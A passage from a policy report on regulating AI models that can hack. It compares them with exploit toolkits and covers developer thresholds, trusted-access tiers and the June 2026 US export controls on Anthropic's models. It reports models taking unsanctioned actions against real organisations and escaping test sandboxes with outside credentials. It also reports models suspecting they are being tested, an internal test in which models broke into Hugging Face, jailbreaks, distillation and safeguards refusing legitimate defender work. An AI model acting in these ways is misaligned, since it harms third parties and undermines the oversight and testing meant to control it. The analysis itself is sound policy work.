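| Cost of one more use | Almost nothing | The developer's fee | Computing power |
| Can the supplier watch, refuse and withdraw? | Rarely, once the buyer has the files | Yes | No |
| Effect of a patch | The exploit fails on patched machines | The model can look for another flaw | The same |
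| How others can copy it | By copying the files | By stealing the weights, or imperfectly by training on its answers | By downloading it |
| Can it act beyond its instructions? | It can spread too far, but only as its code dictates | Yes | Yes, and its developer can't see it |

### What is inside a model

An expert who opens a toolkit can usually say what it does. Google counted 23 exploits in the Coruna toolkit and identified the iOS versions each one affected. A licensing officer could compare such a list with a control list, and a court could use it to infer what the maker intended.

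A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them which exploits the model could write. Experts can only give the model tasks and record how it does. The results depend on the tasks they choose and the computing power they allow, so another tester might reach a different conclusion about the same weights.

This makes the existing legal definitions hard to apply. The Budapest Convention covers tools "designed or adapted primarily" for a computer offence, and the Wassenaar list covers software "specially designed" to deliver or command intrusion software. A model that mostly writes business software doesn't seem to fit either description, but a specialised one might. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, mentions Xanthorox AI, which was built for offensive operations and appeared on criminal forums in early 2025.

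A model is in some ways more like a penetration tester's skill than the software the tester uses. That skill used to move between employers only when the tester changed jobs, and governments could not put it on a control list. An open-weight model puts some of that skill into a file that people can copy.

### Skill and cost

De Gregorio argues that open-weight models let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks that would otherwise be beyond them. Toolkits already do this to some extent, because their developers have already done the difficult work. But if the target runs a software version that a toolkit's exploits don't cover, the user may not know how to proceed. Someone using a model can ask it to adapt the exploit, explain an error or try a different approach.

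The published tests don't measure how far a beginner would get. AISI's testers are specialists who set the model's goal, give it a starting point inside the network and build the software that lets it run commands. A beginner would have to do all this or find a product that does.

Each use of a model costs money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price for Mythos 5.2 of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $40 per million written. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, which would cost between $800 and $4,000 at these prices. At three successes in ten attempts, one complete intrusion would cost about $2,700 to $13,300. This estimate combines a November price with the success rate of an April model, so the cost is probably lower now.

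An attacker with a working exploit can run it against another unpatched gateway for almost nothing, so a toolkit remains the cheaper way to repeat an attack. A model saves money mainly on developing the first exploit, which took the developers in RAND's study a median of 22 days. An exploit written by a model is an ordinary file that anyone can add to a toolkit, and the existing rules on possessing, selling and publishing tools still apply to it.

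### Patches

A hacking toolkit loses value as people install patches, which is why spyware customers keep needing new exploits. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason cyber weapons have rarely decided conflicts between equals. A state that reveals a cyber weapon helps its enemy patch against it, and then needs people to build a replacement. The paper argues that AI removes much of this limit because it can produce replacements without a matching increase in staff.

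Tarn's patch would stop every exploit for the missing check on each gateway that installs it, whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. It would not reduce the model's ability to look for the next flaw.

Models do become less useful against software that defenders keep searching. The Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. An old model may find no exploitable bugs in a program that stronger models have already searched. It would do better against a product whose maker has gone out of business.

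### Who can stop it?

General-purpose AI models and hacking tools differ most in how easily they can be supervised. A developer that hosts its model can monitor customers' requests and refuse them. A toolkit seller can rarely monitor or block use after delivery, as Fortra discovered with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Spyware vendors that host their own products have control similar to an AI developer's, so the advantage comes from hosting, and a state that wants supervision could require toolkit sellers to host their products too.

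A developer can also withdraw a hosted model from all users at once, which the NSA could not do with EternalBlue after losing control of it. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic began restoring access when the government lifted them.

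Supervision has limits. A developer can see that a customer wants to test a hospital's gateway but usually can't tell whether the hospital has agreed. Anthropic therefore blocks penetration testing and exploit writing for everyone on its general-release model, Fable 5.2, and sends those requests to a weaker model. Organisations that pass its checks can apply for Mythos. People can also get around safeguards. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, even on the best-defended systems. Closing an account also doesn't delete an exploit the customer has already saved.

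Nobody supervises an open-weight model unless the person running it chooses to. De Gregorio explains that limits on use, access controls and monitoring fail once people can run the weights on their own machines. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, for far less than it cost to train. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

This makes an open-weight model harder to recall than a leaked exploit. Tarn can't delete the copies of an exploit, but its patch makes them useless against each gateway that installs it. No equivalent patch exists for weights that people have downloaded. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that open-weight models make traditional efforts to cut off an adversary's supplies insufficient.

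A closed model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights. In distillation, a rival trains another model on the first model's answers. Anthropic says others do this to Claude illicitly. The copy is usually imperfect, but its owner can run it without Anthropic's safeguards. Open-weight developers are also catching up through their own work, and AISI says the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

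### Acting beyond instructions

An AI model that works as an agent chooses its own steps, so its user may not know in advance which systems it will access. Hacking toolkits also sometimes do more than their users intended. Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread well beyond their targets, but they followed their code, and a careful reader of that code could have predicted much of what happened.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking test on Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that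 in simulated replays the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

Training seems able to reduce this kind of behaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, the 5.2 models' output included suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models' output did, and Anthropic says this makes the 5.2 models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

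A penetration tester's contract with a hospital names the systems the tester may attack, and an AI agent that enters a supplier's network could cause the tester to break the law. The tester can limit the damage by blocking every connection to systems outside the contract, as one would when running unfamiliar malware.

### Can a developer remove the hacking ability?

A model that writes software well but can't hack would be hard to build, because the two skills overlap so much. To find the missing check in Tarn's gateway, a model has to read the code, work out which commands the device accepts and notice that one route skips the login. A programmer has to do the same to fix the gateway, so a model that couldn't do any of this would be a poor programmer. Even the exploit would help Tarn's engineers test their patch.

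Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The best recent evidence comes from biology, where AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the data for open-weight protein models removed the dangerous ability without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo the effect. Hacking looks harder to filter because models learn to find flaws largely from the same code that teaches them to program, while data about dangerous viruses is a fairly distinct part of biology.

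Another approach, called unlearning, alters a finished model to suppress some of its knowledge. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues tried this in a paper on WMDP, a test that includes multiple-choice questions on hacking. Their method cut a small model's score on those questions from 44% to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and barely reduced its general knowledge. But the model also lost basic knowledge of computer security, which a defender would want. Later that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored most of the suppressed abilities by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. These experiments also tested recall of facts in a model far weaker than today's. A current model might be able to work out a suppressed technique from the code it is given.

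De Gregorio proposes publishing most of a model's weights and placing stricter controls on the components most useful for attack, but admits that this is technically challenging. It would require the model's offensive skill to be contained in separable components, and the unlearning results are not encouraging.

Anthropic has left the offensive cyber ability in place and added safeguards to limit its use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The safeguards need constant adjustment because they have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. In early testing, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. Safeguards of this kind also depend on the developer running the model, so they offer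 no protection once the weights are public.

Some hacking abilities may be easier than others to separate from ordinary programming. Ordinary programmers rarely need to hide from security software or move unnoticed through someone else's network, so a model's developer could probably withhold help with these tasks with less disruption to other users. Testers who imitate real intruders would still object.

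### One more security tool?

Some security specialists think this difference is overstated. Defenders have for decades used automated scanners and "fuzzers", programs that feed odd inputs to other software until it crashes. Criminals use fuzzers too, but few people now propose licensing these programs. Metasploit also gave beginners new abilities. These specialists see an AI model as the next tool in the series, and they would punish people who misuse it and leave everyone else free to use it.

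The best example is the program curl, in which Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying he saw no evidence that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Sceptics also pointed out that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests. VulnCheck's finding that attackers use AI-discovered flaws at about the usual rate also fits the sceptics' view.

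But curl's developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, so the result is good evidence that earlier AI tools were strong and weaker evidence that a model resembles a fuzzer. A fuzzer only reports crashes, whereas Mythos Preview could also write the exploit and, in AISI's simulation, use its access to one machine to take over a network. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it seems, because some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI found the released version much better at writing exploits.

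The sceptics are more convincing about the lawful use of models. A tester who runs a model against a hospital's gateway with permission is doing what testers have long done with Metasploit, and needs much the same contract. The analogy is less help to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. When Rapid7 adds an exploit to Metasploit, it can know which flaw the exploit uses and whether a patch is out, whereas the developer would be releasing the ability to write exploits for flaws that nobody has found yet.

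## How do AI companies decide who may use a model's hacking abilities?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can help Tarn's engineers write an exploit and refuse the same help to a stranger. In published frameworks, the largest developers explain when they will start making this distinction. They test each new model, compare the results with a threshold they set themselves, and add restrictions if the model crosses it.

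### From a test result to a restriction

The tests start from a threat model, an account of who might misuse the AI model and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual method in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company picks a disaster it wants to prevent, such as another NotPetya, and lists the steps an attacker would have to complete. It then looks for bottlenecks, steps such as finding a zero-day that stop most attackers because they take rare skill or a lot of time. Testers check whether the model makes these steps much easier than search engines and existing tools already do.

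Most companies prefer to base the threshold on what the model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it, which is easier to measure but a poor guide to danger. The table paraphrases the thresholds of the forum's members in January 2026, giving only the top level for Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
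| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network unaided, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | Help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or help an expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
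| OpenAI | Write working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

These definitions leave a lot to each company's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum admits that its members have no shared meaning for "significant" help and haven't settled which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Most frameworks also focus on attackers with little skill and generally don't discuss how much a model would help state hackers, who could do the most harm.

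Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), watch accounts for suspicious patterns and limit who gets access.

### When Astra reached "critical"

OpenAI's framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. The company had treated models as High since February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the finding on 1 September.

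OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Its training data might have included information about the test's Chrome flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, in a separate exercise, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine with a hardened operating system.

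OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because the model might cause harm even without a malicious user. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and added monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task.

Despite the finding, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried 20 times would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't, and the classifiers and account checks should catch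 some of them. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the safeguards and had a commercial interest in the release, so outsiders have to trust much of its assessment.

Anthropic took a blunter approach. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of a model like Mythos Preview. A week later it released Fable 5, which passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This also kept many defenders from using the stronger model for security work.

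### Partners, professionals and the public

Those defenders can apply for trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. Both companies now have three broad levels of access: one for the public, one for verified professionals, and one for a smaller group that has the most access.

Anthropic began with the smallest group, opening Project Glasswing to about 50 partners in April 2026 and inviting about 150 more organisations in June. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new partners came from more than 15 countries, all friendly to the United States, according to press reports collected in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure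 in 15+ Countries*.

OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to SecurityBrief, the company reasoned that access should depend on who the user is, how they use the model and what evidence there is for trusting them. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has had Blue and Red tiers since August.

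The table shows the tiers as they stand in early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages of OpenAI.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, account security, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
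| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of a testing record, staff background checks, controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | A detailed review with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models |
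| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation's abilities, intended use and security | Fewer refusals on Astra models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Suppose Tarn hires a small testing firm. To get Red Team Access, the firm can offer a recognised accreditation, such as Britain's CHECK scheme, or a recent CVE credited to it. A CVE credit is weaker evidence than it used to be because AI has made flaws easier to find. For many of the other conditions, including the background checks, Anthropic asks the firm only to attest that it meets them. The firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and its staff must review the results before Tarn sees them. Tarn itself may not send requests to the model.

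No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. In an email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) said it would also keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status.

OpenAI's Red tier completes far more offensive requests than its Blue tier. According to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026), OpenAI tested advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of them through Red. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% through Blue and 1.5% with standard safeguards. The test did not cover ordinary defensive work, so the 2% result is not evidence that Blue blocks it.

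Blue members also have less access to OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI said in September that they would be able to use Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers. In late November, Astra still had its standard safeguards on for Blue members unless they belonged to an organisation approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. Anthropic first gave access to fewer users than OpenAI did, but it now offers more to a defender working alone, because even individual researchers in its lowest tier can use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest cyber model.

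### Records and withdrawal

To use Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some are exempt. When Anthropic introduced this rule in June, it said it would then delete the data and not train models on it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention, and the company adds monitoring designed for cyber work to GPT-6 Cyber.

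These records are sensitive because a tester's requests may describe unfixed flaws in a hospital's network. A thief would want them for the same reason he would want a clearinghouse's list of flaws. Anthropic is preparing a version that lets eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

Both companies can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Individuals on Daybreak Blue can lose approval if they switch off the required account security, and they then have to verify their identity again. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

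### Google's practice and Anthropic's pause

Google has relied more on running the tools itself. In 2025 its researchers used an AI agent called Big Sleep to search for flaws, which they reported to the software's makers. They also tested an agent that writes patches, and people reviewed the patches before sending them to open-source projects. Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations for research. A developer that keeps the tool and shares the findings still has to choose whose code to search, but it avoids having to decide which outsiders to trust with exploits.

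On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The public can still use Fable 5.2, which came out before the pause. Amodei also announced a separate delay in training the next model, from November to January.

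### Topic, intent or content?

Approval doesn't settle every case, because the developer's systems still have to judge each request. Suppose someone gives a model the source code of Tarn's gateway and asks it to find flaws in the login and write exploits for them. The sender could be a Tarn engineer who wants to test a patch, or someone who stole the code.

Under a rule based on topic, a model refuses any request for an exploit. Fable 5.2 handles exploit writing in much this way. The rule is predictable and the sender can't easily talk the model out of it, but the model refuses an engineer with a legitimate need as well as a thief.

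Under a rule based on stated intent, the engineer can get the exploit by explaining that she works for Tarn, but the thief can type the same explanation. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers it linked to the Chinese state told Claude that they worked for a security company and were doing defensive tests.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found a related inconsistency. They gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different introductions. All three refused one request and carried out the other. The researchers, mostly from the security company Irregular, propose ignoring the introduction and rating the technical content on five scales:

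- how much of an attack the model would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

On the first scale, looking for flaws in the code is a minimal contribution, writing an exploit is a meaningful one, and finding and attacking other people's gateways is close to full automation. The sender has asked for an exploit, which is the middle level. The possible harm is probably high because hospitals depend on the device. The work needs an experienced practitioner and would be moderately useful to a defender, and legitimate testers occasionally ask for it.

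Whether the model answers depends on the policy the developer applies to these ratings. The strictest example policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse this one. A developer could also have the model point out the flaw and write the patch but withhold the exploit. That would give the engineer most of what she needs, but it would also show the thief where the flaw is, and he might be able to write the exploit himself.

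The age of a flaw can matter too. Irregular's earlier post *Navigating Dual-Use* suggests that a model might refuse to write an exploit for a newly published flaw but agree to write one for an old flaw that most owners should have patched.

Judging requests by content gives more consistent answers than judging them by intent, and it blocks fewer useful requests than banning the whole topic. However, Linder and colleagues acknowledge that people have to rate the requests for now, and that experts sometimes disagree. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless, as the hackers in the 2025 campaign did. The content also can't distinguish the engineer from the thief, because both sent the same words and code. Verification provides the missing information, so the researchers suggest different policies for users with different levels of verification.

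### Where the controls have failed

Verification has also failed. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. The report appeared within weeks of the model's announcement, when only a few dozen organisations were supposed to have access. Even a small number of partner organisations can include many people, counting their employees and contractors.

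In February, the Frontier Model Forum described why vetting users is generally difficult: applicants can invent credentials, people change jobs, legitimate organisations employ some dishonest staff, and checking everyone by hand is slow. OpenAI has since found a technical fault in its identity checks. It removed the affected individual accounts from Daybreak Blue, apologised and told their owners to apply again.

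Access tiers also restrict only customers, not a company's internal testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test for which the company had reduced their refusals.

The safeguards have also blocked plenty of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Even researchers approved to use OpenAI's earlier cyber model ran into persistent refusals, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, and the company trained that model's successor partly in response. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic lets approved users report mistaken blocks, but its reviews for Red Team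 Access are taking longer than its two-week target.

### Who should get access first?

Most proposals for helping defenders are versions of "differential access", in which developers give defenders more access than others, or earlier access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set out a range of options in 2025, from promoting low-risk tools widely to restricting the most dangerous ones to a few trusted defenders. Glasswing is close to the strict end. It gave its partners a head start, but Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

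Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, far too many for it to vet as closely as its first partners. One answer is to put the model inside a product that does only defensive work. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security to scan their own code and suggest patches. Anthropic limits direct interaction with the model to reduce misuse, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Tarn could find its missing check this way without anyone there learning to write an exploit, but an incident responder with an unusual problem would soon need something the product can't do.

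Cost is another barrier. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

The main objection to all these schemes is that private companies are choosing whom to protect. Tarn's gateway matters a great deal to the hospitals that use it, but Tarn would probably not have met Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people affected. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A grid operator outside the United States that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government. The companies also have commercial interests. Amazon, one of the first Glasswing partners, is a major investor in Anthropic. Some researchers complain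 that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Defenders of the schemes can reply that somebody has to choose, because a release broad enough to reach every hospital would also reach the gangs that attack hospitals. They can add that giving a few organizations access also protects people whom no AI company would have admitted. If the maintainers of a widely used login library fix a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of shared software, but a hospital benefits less if it depends on a product from a small company or on software its own staff wrote.

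The companies' right to choose seems easiest to defend in the first weeks after a new ability appears, when nobody else knows enough about the model to draw up a list of approved users. It gets harder to defend as the schemes become permanent. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can try again after seven days, but neither company's published terms mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Both could publish how many applicants they reject, by country and size of organisation, and let an independent panel hear appeals. Governments could also do more of the vetting, as Britain does when it approves penetration testers under CHECK, but applicants abroad might then need a foreign government's approval.

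## What have governments done to control AI models that can hack?

Until mid-2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether a model was too good at hacking to release. On 2 June, the US government ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme for examining such models before release. Ten days later, it used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two of them, which in practice made both unavailable to everyone.

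### The order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. Officials also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting others, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

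Under the planned framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

An alert from the law firm Wiley, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), describes this as access for 30 days before release. The order counts those days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public a month later, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

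The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing one, but this leaves in place any powers officials have under other laws. It also directs CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it sets up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

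Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework, and the government did not publish the result. It has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a known test, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as how long a decision takes or how a developer can contest it. Smaller developers have complained about the arrangement, and the secrecy does hurt them most. Anthropic spent ten weeks in talks with officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies while the officials worked out their approach, but a start-up with nobody in Washington has to guess whether its model would qualify.

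### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Project Glasswing's partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says he forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

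The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know whether other companies' models had the same abilities, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

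Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step taken at the government's request. It had received no public order to limit the release, but the government had just restricted a competitor's models.

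On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick attributed the decision to commitments Anthropic had made. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several, including expanded early access for government testers to models and safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The voluntary framework was meant to provide much of this, but the government got it from a company whose main product it had just taken off the market.

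### How serious was the jailbreak?

The two sides gave very different accounts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. InfoQ (2026) reported that he also wrote, during the shutdown, that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible.

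Anthropic says the technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreign attackers could use a model outside US jurisdiction to get anything the export control denied them.

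Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined its safeguards from before and after the episode and judged both extraordinarily strong. Their judgment is the closest thing to a neutral opinion, but it comes secondhand from Anthropic.

The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and on 12 June officials could not rule out that a more persistent user would get further by the same route. They also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's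 jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier helped end the dispute, but it also blocks more harmless requests from legitimate users during ordinary coding.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose one of Tarn's engineers in Finland pastes the gateway's code into Fable and asks what is wrong with the login. The request travels to a computer in the United States, where the model runs, and an explanation of the missing check comes back. Whether Lutnick's letter was lawful depends largely on whether anything in that exchange counts as an export.

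The model's weights are the easiest part to fit into export law, which covers technology as well as goods and software. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the June letter was apparently the first time the department had treated a model itself as a controlled item. The Finnish engineer never receives the weights, so a control on them alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people it needed to fix the safeguards.

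The government therefore had to treat access to the running model as a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. The engineer sees the model's answer but learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

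Officials could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can distil the model by training another one on its answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models with object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as a deemed export under the rules. The comparison is less useful for the engineer in Finland, because sending object code abroad is still an export, although Anthropic doesn't send its users object code either.

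### What Commerce had said about the cloud

The department had answered similar questions before. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), told a company in a letter that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, a check Anthropic turned out to need 17 years later. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who use a program online without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions and one from 2011, and that all three are still on the bureau's website.

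The 2009 letter and the 2014 opinion leave the government more room than this suggests. The letter says that a provider exports technology if it sends a user non-public technical data, such as instructions, on how to use the service. The opinion says that, although no software is exported, "there may be export of technology in this context". Both also dealt with services that process what the customer supplies, whereas Fable can give customers technical information they didn't have.

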